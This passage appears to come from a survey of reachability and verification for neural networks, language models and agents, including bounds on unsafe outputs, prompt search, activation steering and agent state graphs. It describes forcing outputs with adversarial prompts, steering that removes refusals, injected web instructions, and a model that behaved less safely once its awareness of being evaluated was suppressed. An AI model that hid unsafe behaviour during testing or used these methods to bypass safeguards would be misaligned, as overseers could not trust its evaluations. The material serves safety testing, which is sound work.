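| First symbol is 1 | 65% | 65% | 2 of 3 |
| Odd number of 1s | 46% | 50% | 2 of 3 |

In two of the three runs in the last row, the method returned the correct machine for the language of sequences with an odd number of 1s, even though the transformers had not learned that language. On average, their first mistakes came after about 17 symbols. The search stopped because it had found no conflict on the short sequences it examined. An engineer who inspected only the extracted machine would wrongly conclude that the transformer worked.

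In another experiment, extraction explained why transformers failed. Adriaensen and Maene trained the transformers only on valid sequences, so the transformers never saw a sequence that had broken a rule beyond repair. For the language of only 1s, accuracy on a mixed test set fell to zero. The extracted machines matched the transformers perfectly and lacked the state that records a broken rule.

### Networks whose states are finite by construction

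A recurrent network with n units that each output 0 or 1 has at most 2ⁿ states, so a search of its reachable states must eventually finish. *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (2026) credits McCulloch and Pitts with showing in 1943 that networks of such threshold units are equivalent to finite-state machines. Other recurrent networks have finitely many states only because computers round their values.

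For the one-neuron network, suppose the computer keeps b binary digits of h after each step and drops the rest. The state is then determined by the last b inputs, and the search finds all 2ᵇ states within b rounds. One of these states exceeds 0.999 when b is ten, but none does when b is nine, so the failure can never happen at nine digits. A proof for one precision therefore does not apply to another.

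In this example every value the computer can store is reachable, but that isn't always so. Measurements for trained neural networks are scarce. The closest comparison is *Recursive Memory for Prediction and Generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026), which studies a simpler system that also updates a single number after each binary input. The number is an estimated probability that a hidden process is in one of two modes, and the system rounds it to a grid after every step. One version, which answers questions about future inputs, can reach 29 of its 72 possible states. Another, which generates sequences of 10,000 symbols more precisely, can reach only 3,139 of 458,825. A search can therefore take much less work than the number of possible states suggests, though these results don't show how large the difference would be for a neural network.

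## Searching the tree of a language model's possible responses

A language model's state is its context. The model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum context length, so the number of possible contexts is finite. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a language model as a finite Markov chain, a system that moves between finitely many states with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

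With a vocabulary of V tokens and a context of up to K tokens, there are V + V² + … + Vᴷ states. Each step appends a token and, if the context is full, drops the oldest one, so every state has V successors. With V = 2 and K = 3 there are 14 states, and Zekri and colleagues found all the transition probabilities of a toy model of this size by running it on each state. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-4's vocabulary at about 100,000 tokens. With that vocabulary, there are (10⁵)³² = 10¹⁶⁰ possible contexts of just 32 tokens, far too many to list.

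It is more useful to ask how probable the harmful responses are than to ask which of these states are reachable. If the model samples from its full distribution, every response is reachable, including every harmful one. This is because the softmax function, which turns the model's scores into probabilities, never returns exactly 0, so any token can follow any context. The model can therefore go from one full context to any other in K steps by writing it out, however unlikely that is.

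### Why probability makes a search possible

For a given prompt, the possible responses form a tree. The root is the empty response, each branch adds a token, and a special end token completes a response. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

The probabilities of all sequences of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can have a probability above 0.001. If responses have at most 32 tokens, fewer than 32,000 unfinished sequences exceed 0.001, whatever the size of the vocabulary. A search can visit all of them. However, the sequences it skips may have a large total probability. If a model spread its probability evenly over a million responses, none of them would exceed 0.001 and the search would skip them all.

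*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) discards unlikely tokens. At each step it keeps only the most probable ones, with a limit k on their number and another limit on their total probability. If k is 3, there are at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of ten tokens, and a model checker can compute the probability that a property holds. The result applies to the restricted process, in which the model never chooses a discarded token.

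*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) shows why such a check can be worth doing on a model that passes all its tests. The paper builds a Markov chain from the outputs of a small model that plans manufacturing steps, which had 100% test accuracy. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it did not reveal that the model gave some probability to other plans, which sampling could produce.

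### How BEAVER searches the tree

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that accounts for unlikely tokens when it computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a model's response to one prompt is safe. The tool requires the model's next-token probabilities and a checker, which is any deterministic program that labels a complete response as safe or violating.

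BEAVER stores the sequences it has explored in a tree, called a token trie. The leaves of this tree form the frontier, and each leaf is confirmed safe, confirmed violating or unresolved. The search works as follows:

1. Start with the empty response as the only leaf. It is unresolved and has probability 1.
2. Select the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
3. If it is a complete response, run the checker and mark it as safe or violating.
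4. If it is unfinished, run the model on it once (a forward pass) and add a leaf for each possible next token.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance, ε, or a budget of forward passes runs out.

The lower bound on the probability of a safe response is the total probability of the confirmed safe leaves, and the upper bound adds the unresolved ones. If 0.60 of the probability is confirmed safe, 0.15 is confirmed violating and 0.25 is unresolved, this probability lies between 0.60 and 0.85. The bounds are sound because a sequence's probability equals the total probability of all complete responses that begin with it, provided that generation always ends. The leaves therefore account for every response exactly once. Adding new leaves doesn't change the bounds and checking a response can only narrow them, so an engineer can stop at any time and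 still have valid bounds.

In an example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a toy model answers a request to list all the files in a directory. The checker rejects any response that contains `rm`, `chmod` or `/etc/passwd`, and ε is 0.08:

| Selected sequence | Probability | Result | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1.00 | `ls` 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12, `chmod` 0.05, `cat` 0.05, end 0.03 | 0 to 1 |
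| `ls` | 0.60 | `-la` 0.36, end 0.18, `-R` 0.06 | 0 to 1 |
| `ls -la` | 0.36 | end 0.30, `.` 0.06 | 0 to 1 |
| `ls -la` (end) | 0.30 | Safe | 0.30 to 1 |
| `ls` (end) | 0.18 | Safe | 0.48 to 1 |
| `echo` | 0.15 | `~` 0.10, end 0.05 | 0.48 to 1 |
| `rm` | 0.12 | `-rf` 0.10, end 0.02 | 0.48 to 1 |
| `echo ~` | 0.10 | end 0.10 | 0.48 to 1 |
| `rm -rf` | 0.10 | `/home` 0.09, end 0.01 | 0.48 to 1 |
| `echo ~` (end) | 0.10 | Safe | 0.58 to 1 |
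| `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | end 0.09 | 0.58 to 1 |
| `rm -rf /home` (end) | 0.09 | Violating | 0.58 to 0.91 |

Every remaining leaf has a probability below 0.08, so the search stops after eight forward passes with 0.33 of the probability unresolved. In this example, no later token can undo a violation, so the tool could reject `rm` and `chmod` as soon as they appear. This would save three passes and lower the upper bound to 0.83.

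Adding a leaf for each of 100,000 tokens would be slow, so BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens at each step and at most 10,000 frontier leaves. The upper bound includes the probability of everything BEAVER drops, so the bounds remain sound for the full model.

### Why it selects the most probable sequence

Verifying a prompt to tolerance ε means resolving every sequence with a probability above ε. Any method that starts from the empty response and expands one sequence per forward pass must therefore expand every unfinished sequence above ε. BEAVER expands exactly those sequences, so no such method can reach the tolerance in fewer passes. A sequence is never more probable than the shorter sequences it extends, so BEAVER reaches each sequence above ε before selecting any less probable one.

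Even so, the bounds may not narrow as fast as possible. Suppose one unfinished sequence has probability 0.5 and could continue in thousands of ways, while another has probability 0.4 and almost always ends at the next token. Expanding the second would settle nearly 0.4 of the probability in one pass, but BEAVER expands the first. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested a rule that favours parts of the tree where violations have already been found. For one model's code completions, this rule left 122 of 300 prompts undecided instead of 143, but used 30% more passes.

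### What the experiments found

The revised version of the paper reports tests on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each of the three tasks has 300 prompts, which combine an ordinary request with adversarial instructions:

- **Privacy:** the model completes an email address, and the checker looks for any of 3,294 real addresses from the Enron email collection. Responses have at most 16 tokens.
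- **Insecure code:** the model continues a C or C++ file just before a line labelled insecure. The checker applies a set of pattern rules, and responses have at most 32 tokens.
- **Toxicity:** the model continues a provocative sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify scores the result. The limit is again 32 tokens.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the upper bound on a safe response is below 0.9, safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9, and open otherwise. A "safe" prompt can therefore still produce a violation up to 10% of the time, which would be far too often for many uses. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order:

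| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |
| Mean forward passes per prompt | 19 | 1,139 | 538 |
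| Mean time per prompt | 3.5 s | 133 s | 123 s |

The search works best on short responses with few plausible alternatives, such as email addresses. On insecure code, it left 46% of the cases open. Lowering the tolerance leaves fewer cases open, but each tenfold reduction took five to seven times as many passes. For Qwen3-4B, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 cut the number of open code prompts from 176 to 99. With 32 prompts running at once, a full set of 300 prompts took less than 25 minutes on one graphics processor (two processors for the largest model).

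The baseline draws complete responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. With the same budget, BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many risky prompts on insecure code and 7.6 times as many on toxicity. On privacy, the two methods gave almost identical results, but the baseline needed 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

The figure of 7.6 makes sampling look worse than it is, because the baseline has to meet the same standard of certainty as BEAVER. Ordinary statistics could settle many of these prompts with a few samples. For example, if at most 10% of a model's responses were toxic, a sample of ten would contain six or more toxic responses about once in 6,800 tries. BEAVER's bounds have the advantage of carrying no such chance of error.

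### Limits of the guarantee

Each result covers a single prompt. To generalize to other prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treat their 300 prompts as a random sample from a larger set, such as 10,000 combinations for privacy. They conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the privacy prompts in that set are risky for every model. This conclusion doesn't apply to prompts constructed in other ways.

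The length limit works like the depth bound in bounded model checking. BEAVER treats a response cut off at 32 tokens as complete, so it would not detect a violation at token 33. Longer responses also split the probability among more sequences, so the search requires more computation. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are particularly difficult to search. For two such models, Wadhwa and colleagues drew reasoning texts at random and searched only the short answers that followed.

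The main results apply to sampling at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Many deployments use a lower temperature or drop unlikely tokens, which concentrates the probability on fewer responses. BEAVER can search that distribution too, often with fewer passes. With one typical combination of these settings, Qwen3-4B had only nine open code prompts and needed 305 passes on average. With greedy decoding, it had none and needed 27 passes. The number of risky prompts fell from 103 to 85, so a result for one setting doesn't carry over to another.

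The guarantee also doesn't cover errors by the checker. If Detoxify misses an insult, BEAVER counts the response as safe. The results also depend on the cutoff for calling a response toxic. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for one model from 243 to 201.

The computed probabilities also vary slightly from run to run. Wadhwa and colleagues found that two runs with identical settings disagreed on three to six of the 300 prompts. They call the bounds deterministic, but that is true only for a fixed set of computed probabilities.

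### Rare violations

A violation that occurs once in 10,000 responses is well below the 10% threshold in these experiments, but a widely used model would produce it often. BEAVER is poorly suited to showing that violations are this rare, because that would require an unresolved probability below 0.0001. For Qwen3-4B's code completions, the unresolved probability still averaged 0.15 after more than 6,000 passes per prompt.

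Plain sampling can give an upper bound on the probability of a violation, though only a statistical one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for the probability of a yes-or-no event. If n samples contain no violation, the 99% interval runs from 0 to about 5.3/n, so an upper bound of 0.0001 takes about 53,000 samples. The lower bound stays at 0 until a violation is sampled.

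To raise the lower bound, Nazeri and colleagues search the tree for harmful responses. They find a direction that separates the model's activations on harmful examples from those on harmless ones, and use it to choose promising branches. The bound remains sound even if the direction guides the search badly, because the method adds up the probabilities that the unmodified model gives to the harmful responses it finds, and their total can't exceed the true probability of harm.

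Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented this method and gave it the same budget as BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. It certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did with both models they tried. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, for example, it certified 20 prompts, compared with BEAVER's 47. But this comparison used the 10% threshold, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for much rarer events.

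*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a third approach, importance sampling. The method uses activation steering to create an unsafe version of the model and samples responses from that version. To correct for the change, it weights each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

For example, suppose a harmful response has probability 0.0001 in the original model and 0.1 in the unsafe one. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe model will contain it, each with a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001. Plain sampling from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of producing that response at least once in 500 tries. The paper reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of about this size. But if the unsafe model rarely produces a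 kind of harmful response, the estimate can easily miss it.

| Method | Result | Certainty | What it can establish about a violation with probability 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAVER | Lower and upper bounds | No sampling error | Can find it with a small enough tolerance, but can rarely show that violations are no more common |
| Plain sampling | Confidence interval | Statistical | A useful upper bound, but only with tens of thousands of samples |
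| Guided search | Lower bound | No sampling error | Can prove that violations are at least this common |
| Importance sampling | Estimate | No guaranteed bound | A good estimate from a few hundred samples if the unsafe model covers the relevant responses |

### Which outputs a prompt can force

The methods so far fix the prompt and search the responses. One can also fix a desired output and ask whether some prompt forces the model to produce it. In control theory, which studies how inputs can steer a system, the set of all outputs that can be forced this way is called the reachable output set.

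*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to analyse language models in this way. It defines a meaning as a class of equivalent sentences and concludes that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though with small probability. The proof relies on idealised assumptions about the model and its training data.

Later that year, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how often they could force a model to produce a particular next token. For each short passage from Wikipedia, they searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, when placed before the passage, would make greedy decoding continue it with a chosen token. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, all small and old by current standards. They used a greedy search for prompts of one to three tokens and greedy coordinate gradient, which uses the model's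 gradients to choose which tokens to swap, for longer ones.

| Target token | Success with up to ten tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that actually came next in the passage | At least 97% for every model |
| One of the 75 tokens the model considered most likely | At least 85% for every model |
| A token from a random position in the model's ranking | 46% for Falcon-7b |

Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. An attacker may therefore be able to force an output even if it has a low probability under ordinary prompts.

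These percentages are under-approximations. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens, and a search that tries a tiny fraction of them can't show that no prompt produces the target token. Bhargava and colleagues also tested only the first output token, and forcing a whole sentence may be much harder.

Proving that an output is unreachable requires an over-approximation. Bhargava and colleagues derive one for a single self-attention layer, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. The layer's output at each position is the sum of two parts, one from the prompt and one from the fixed text. If the fixed text pushes the output away from the target, the prompt has to cancel that push. They prove that k prompt tokens can cancel at most kγ, where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the token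 vectors. If the push is larger than kγ, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target.

*When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of the field, describes these results as lower and upper bounds, but the searches apply to complete models and the theorem to one layer. Together, they therefore do not show whether the 54% of random targets that the search missed are unreachable.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, ask a less demanding question about whole conversations. They measure a property of the response, such as its length or formality, and divide the possible values into N ranges. They then draw prompts at random and record which ranges the responses fall into. The following number of samples is enough to find every range whose probability is at least p, with confidence 1 − δ:

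m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)).

With ten ranges and p = δ = 0.05, this comes to 104 samples, whatever the size of the model or the number of turns in the conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that control was fragile and depended heavily on the model and the task. Often, some starting points could not reach values that others could.

This is compatible with the high success rates of Bhargava and colleagues because the two studies define reachability differently. Cheng and colleagues ignore any result that occurs with a probability below p when prompts are drawn from their chosen distribution. Bhargava and colleagues count an output as reachable if any prompt produces it, even a meaningless string of tokens that no ordinary user would type. A model can therefore be hard for users to control and still be vulnerable to an attacker who can search for prompts.

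## Which activations a prompt can produce

A tester with access to a model's internals can look for failures without finding prompts that trigger them. With activation steering, the tester adds a vector to the activations at some layer and sees what the model writes. If the steered model fails, the tester then needs to know whether a user who can only type text could cause the same failure. An activation is prompt-reachable if some text input produces it without outside intervention.

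Prompts can produce almost none of the vectors in activation space. A model has finitely many tokens, so we could number all its possible prompts, even with no limit on their length. Activations are vectors of real numbers, and there are too many of those to number. A point drawn from a continuous distribution over activation space therefore has probability zero of being one that a prompt produces.

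This may matter little in practice, as the one-neuron network shows. Its reachable states are the multiples of 1/2ᵏ between 0 and 1, which leave out almost every number in that range. Some input sequence can still bring the network as close as we like to any of the missing numbers. It never reaches 0.6, for example, but ten inputs can take it to 614/1,024, which is about 0.5996.

### Different prompts give different activations

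Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, study the hidden vector at the last position of a prompt, from which the model predicts the next token. They prove that, with probability 1, no two prompts produce the same vector. In mathematical terms, the map from prompts to vectors is injective. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The model is a transformer in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. Its vocabulary and maximum context length are finite.
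- Every operation is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. The activation functions in all 18 models that they surveyed meet this condition. ReLU doesn't, because of its corner at 0.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and training consists of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

For two prompts s and s', let r(s; θ) be the last hidden vector when the weights are θ, and define

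h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s'; θ)‖².

The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a polynomial in one variable is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots. So finding one choice of weights for which the two vectors differ proves that the prompts collide only on a set of weights with no volume. If the prompts differ in length or in their last token, weights that output the last token's embedding and position give different vectors. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position.

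Random initial weights thus have zero probability of making two given prompts collide. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can't map a region of weights with positive volume into a set with zero volume. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

The theorem is about a random draw of weights, so it doesn't prove that a particular trained model has no collisions. Anyone could create a collision by giving two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for collisions as well. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding none. One of the closest pairs in Llama-3.1-8B was two copies of a code snippet that differed only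 in the blank lines at the end.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real computers store numbers with finite precision. A hidden vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values, but a vocabulary of 128,255 tokens allows more than 2⁶⁷⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of those prompts must share a last hidden vector. A search over billions of pairs is still very unlikely to find such a pair.

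### Recovering the prompt

If every prompt has its own activations, the activations identify the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, SipIt, which needs the model's weights and the hidden vectors at every position of one layer. It works because the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point:

1. Start with an empty prefix.
2. Add a token that has not yet been tried at this position, and run the model up to the chosen layer.
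3. If the resulting vector matches the observed one to within a tolerance, keep the token and move to the next position. Otherwise, try another token.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most 640,000 trials, even though there are about 10⁹⁰ such prompts. SipIt also uses gradients to guess which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

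SipIt can still identify the correct next token if the observed vector contains a small error. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the vectors that two different next tokens would produce. If the error is less than Δ/2, only the correct token's vector lies within Δ/2 of the observed one.

### Steered activations have no matching prompt

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask whether some prompt could produce a steered model's activations. They consider steering that adds the same vector v at every position and prove three theorems for different choices of v.

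If the steering vector v is random, a steered activation has zero probability of equaling the natural activation of any prompt. The proof adds v to one side of the distance h(θ) and then repeats Nikolaou and colleagues' argument.

Engineers usually compute v from the model itself. They average the activations over prompts that show some behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that don't. This difference of means is also a real-analytic function of the weights, so the same kind of proof works. Each set must contain at least two prompts, because with one prompt in each, v would be the difference between two natural activations, and adding v to the second would give the first.

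The second theorem also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat models usually begin every prompt with the same marker, which violates the second assumption. Choosing different example weights would probably fix the proof.

An adversary could choose v to be the difference between two natural activations. The steered activation would then match another prompt's activation at one position, but the third theorem shows that the match almost surely fails at the next position.

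Mishra and colleagues tested this on three chat models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used one steering vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests and another that gives it an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from the natural activations, but it failed at the first token on the steered activations for every model and prompt. Taking the nearest token at each position instead usually recovered the original prompt, and running that prompt gave the unsteered response.

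The one-neuron network can show the same pattern. From state 0, the input 1 leads to 1/2. Adding 0.1 gives 0.6, which is neither of the possible successors, 0 and 1/2. It is closer to 1/2, so choosing the nearer successor still recovers the original input, 1.

SipIt's failure at the first token is weak evidence that no prompt could produce the steered activations. The first position has only as many natural activations as the vocabulary has tokens, and a steered activation is very unlikely to equal one of them. SipIt also searches only for prompts of the same length as the original, so it can't find one that starts with a long preamble.

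For this reason, Mishra and colleagues also placed up to 64 example exchanges before the request. With 32 or more, the Llama model began to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In another test, the model was told to copy a steered response word for word and did so, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. The same behaviour can therefore arise from different internal states, so a tester who looks only for matching activations could miss a prompt that causes the failure.

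### Close enough to cause the same failure

The theorem for random vectors applies even if v is too small to affect the output. If v had a length of 10⁻⁹, almost surely no prompt would produce exactly the steered activations, yet the model would almost certainly write the same text. The lack of an exact match is therefore not evidence of abnormal behaviour. It follows almost automatically because prompts can produce only a countable set of activations, while the activation space is continuous.

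Testing is meant to find out whether any prompt leads to a state from which the model fails. With greedy decoding, small enough changes to the activations don't change any token of a response, unless two tokens are exactly tied for most likely. A prompt whose activations come close enough to the steered ones would therefore cause the same failure.

Suppose steering takes the one-neuron network to 0.6, and the system fails whenever h exceeds 0.55. No input sequence leads to 0.6, but the inputs 1, 1 lead to 0.75, so users can cause the failure. Now suppose steering takes the network to 1.05, and the system fails whenever h exceeds 1. This failure is spurious, because no input sequence brings h to 1. Both steered states are unreachable, so knowing that a steered state is unreachable isn't enough to determine whether users can cause the failure.

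Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work. Their theorems also do not cover quantized models, which store numbers with only a few bits, because rounding is not analytic and maps ranges of values to the same number. They repeated their tests on one model quantized to four bits and again found no match.

### How near steered states lie to natural ones

Some recent studies compare steered activations with those that ordinary prompts produce. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The average activations for the seven answers lie around a loop. Steering in a straight line from one day to another cuts across the loop, and the model's probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours or goes to unrelated words.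 Steering along a curve fitted through the averages instead moves the probability from each day to the next, and the outputs stay close to natural ones.

Almost no point on that curve is exactly prompt-reachable either, so exact reachability can't explain why the curve works better. It probably works better because it stays near natural states. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar effect in a model that predicts a distribution of numbers, where steering the mean in a straight line also made the distribution too wide.

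Steering strength also affects how a failure should be interpreted. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses from three models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters. As they increased the strength, the share of coherent responses with the intended trait rose and then fell, while incoherent responses became more common. Overall success rates were between 11% and 23%. A failure that appears only at high strength may therefore result from disrupting the model and be weak evidence of what prompts can do.

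Steering also resembles part of what prompts do. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, compared a model's activations for the same texts or images under two different instructions. Simple maps, such as adding one fixed vector, explained much of the change. But the researchers needed an affine map, which can also mix dimensions, to nearly recover how the activations were arranged under the second instruction.

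Distance from natural activations doesn't reliably indicate which results are spurious. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, point out that adding a large shift v to an activation h is harmless if the next layer's weights W satisfy Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh. Other shifts activate pathways that the model doesn't use on natural inputs, and may still produce the expected answer.

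Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can identify these misleading successes. They added hidden pathways to four language models and made sure the pathways stayed inactive on all their benchmark prompts. This let them determine which of 1.4 million interventions relied on the pathways. On a task about gendered pronouns, they compared successes that relied on a hidden pathway with successes that didn't. Two standard distance measures ranked the successes that relied on a hidden pathway as further from natural activations only 21% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

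A check on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later unit within the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. The check ranked the pairs correctly 82% to 100% of the time when the pathway pushed individual units out of range. When only the combination of values was unusual, it ranked them correctly 39% to 70% of the time in the three larger models.

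All these studies define "natural" by a sample of ordinary prompts, which misses some of the activations that prompts can produce. An attacker's meaningless string of tokens might produce activations far outside the sample. A pathway that is inactive on every benchmark prompt might still become active on some other text.

### What white-box tests add

White-box tests have access to a model's internals, so they can search its activation space directly, while black-box tests use only its inputs and outputs. A direct search can include activations that no prompt produces, much as a scan test can load a chip with a state that it never enters in normal use. The search over-approximates what users can reach only if it covers a region that contains every activation a prompt can produce. Trying a few steering vectors checks only a few points in that region.

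| Test | A failure means | No failure means |
|---|---|---|
| A set of prompts | Users can cause it | Other prompts may still cause one |
| A full search of a region containing all prompt-reachable activations | It may be spurious | No prompt can cause this failure |
| A few steering vectors | It may be spurious | Other activations, including prompt-reachable ones, may still cause one |

No one has done a full search of this kind for a large language model, so current steering tests belong in the last row.

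Some researchers want white-box tests because these tests can find failures that prompt tests miss. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary of the debate, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access. Che and colleagues (2025) treat black-box results as a lower bound and find that tampering with activations or weights exposes failures more reliably.

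Mishra and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic that supports white-box testing. A Claude model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, but when researchers used steering to suppress its awareness of being evaluated, its unsafe behaviour increased, reaching 8% in one trial. If a model can recognise test prompts, ordinary use may produce internal states that those prompts never do.

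Mishra and colleagues want evaluators to report results from prompts separately from results from editing activations, because users of a closed model can't edit its activations. In their own tests, a version of Llama-3-8B trained to withstand changes to its activations refused all 572 harmful requests under ordinary conditions, but failed to refuse 91% of them when steered. Any response without a typical refusal phrase counted as a successful attack, even if it was incoherent.

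These positions are compatible, since one is about how to find failures and the other is about how to describe them. Separate reporting seems right for a closed model, as long as evaluators don't dismiss a failure just because no prompt can produce its exact activations. If the weights are public, anyone can steer the model, so steering vectors should count as allowed inputs and the failures they cause as real.

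After finding a white-box failure in a closed model, a tester can search for a prompt that causes the same behaviour, whether or not the activations match. Finding one proves that the failure is real, but an unsuccessful search doesn't rule it out. When the tester wants to know how often a given prompt leads to harm, importance sampling partly avoids this problem because it estimates that rate for the original model.

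## Enumerating the states of an agent and its environment

An agent's full state includes its context, its memory and its environment, such as files and external services. This state almost never repeats, because the context keeps growing within a run and the wording differs between runs. Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, collected 1,721 customer-support conversations in which the agents wrote 18,254 distinct messages. Of the last 100 conversations, 99 contained a message that had not appeared in any earlier conversation.

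Even a much smaller state may seldom recur. Song (2025), in *Where to Search*, recorded 34,651 steps of an agent that used a language model to search for a formula to fit a dataset. The state was the current formula, yet only about 2% of the formulas lay on a loop that led back to them, so a table of visited states would save little work. The 2% figure leaves out rare steps and rises as more of them are included. It also counts two ways of writing the same formula as different states.

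### A few facts in place of the full state

Testers therefore keep only a few true-or-false facts that matter for safety. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) gives examples such as whether the agent can write files, whether it is inside a protected directory and whether it has made an irreversible call. A function maps a run's transcript to the values of these facts. With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ abstract states, however long the transcript is.

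The result is a graph in which each node is a combination of facts, labelled with the ones that are true, and each arrow is an action that leads from one combination to another. Researchers in model checking call this a Kripke structure.

The same action can have different results in full states that share a node. In the shop that Kamath and colleagues studied, for example, a refund may or may not follow the rule about payment methods. A tester could add a fact about the payment method or split "refund" into two actions. The tester could also draw one arrow for each possible result, as CEGAR does, and accept some false alarms.

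### The model as an unrestricted chooser

The tester also has to decide which actions the model might take at each node. The simplest choice is to include every action the surrounding software permits. *AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint on checking agents, takes this approach. According to *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), it treats the model as a non-deterministic oracle inside a finite-state machine defined by the orchestration layer, the program that connects the model to its tools.

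This over-approximates the agent and requires no knowledge of its weights. Song gives each move from f to g a value between 0 and 1 for the agent, and a value for the "safety envelope" that is 1 if the move is permitted and 0 if it isn't. If the agent's value never exceeds the envelope's, every sequence of moves the agent can make is also a path through the envelope.

A proof about the graph therefore still holds if the developer replaces the model or changes its prompt. It also holds if an attacker plants instructions in a web page that the agent reads, because the attacker can only make the model choose a different permitted action, and the graph already includes every permitted action. The drawback is that the graph also contains paths that no real model would take.

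*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) instead queries the language model for its action at each state and follows only that action. This gives an exact answer with fewer states, but only for one model with a fixed random seed. The model must also choose from the current state alone, and someone must still write a formal model of the environment.

### An example with three facts

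Suppose a tester tracks whether an agent is logged in, whether it holds private data and whether it has sent such data outside. At the start, all three facts are false. The agent has three actions:

- **Log in** is always allowed.
- **Read** fetches private data and requires a login.
- **Send** is always allowed, but it only counts as sending data outside if the agent holds private data.

The step-by-step search gives:

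| Depth | New state | Action that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fact is true | (start) |
| 1 | Logged in | Log in |
| 2 | Logged in, holding data | Read |
| 3 | Logged in, holding data, data sent | Send |
| 4 | None | |

The search ends after reaching four of the eight combinations. No sequence of actions leads to the other four, in which the agent either holds data without a login or has sent data that it doesn't hold. The search reaches the bad state at depth 3.

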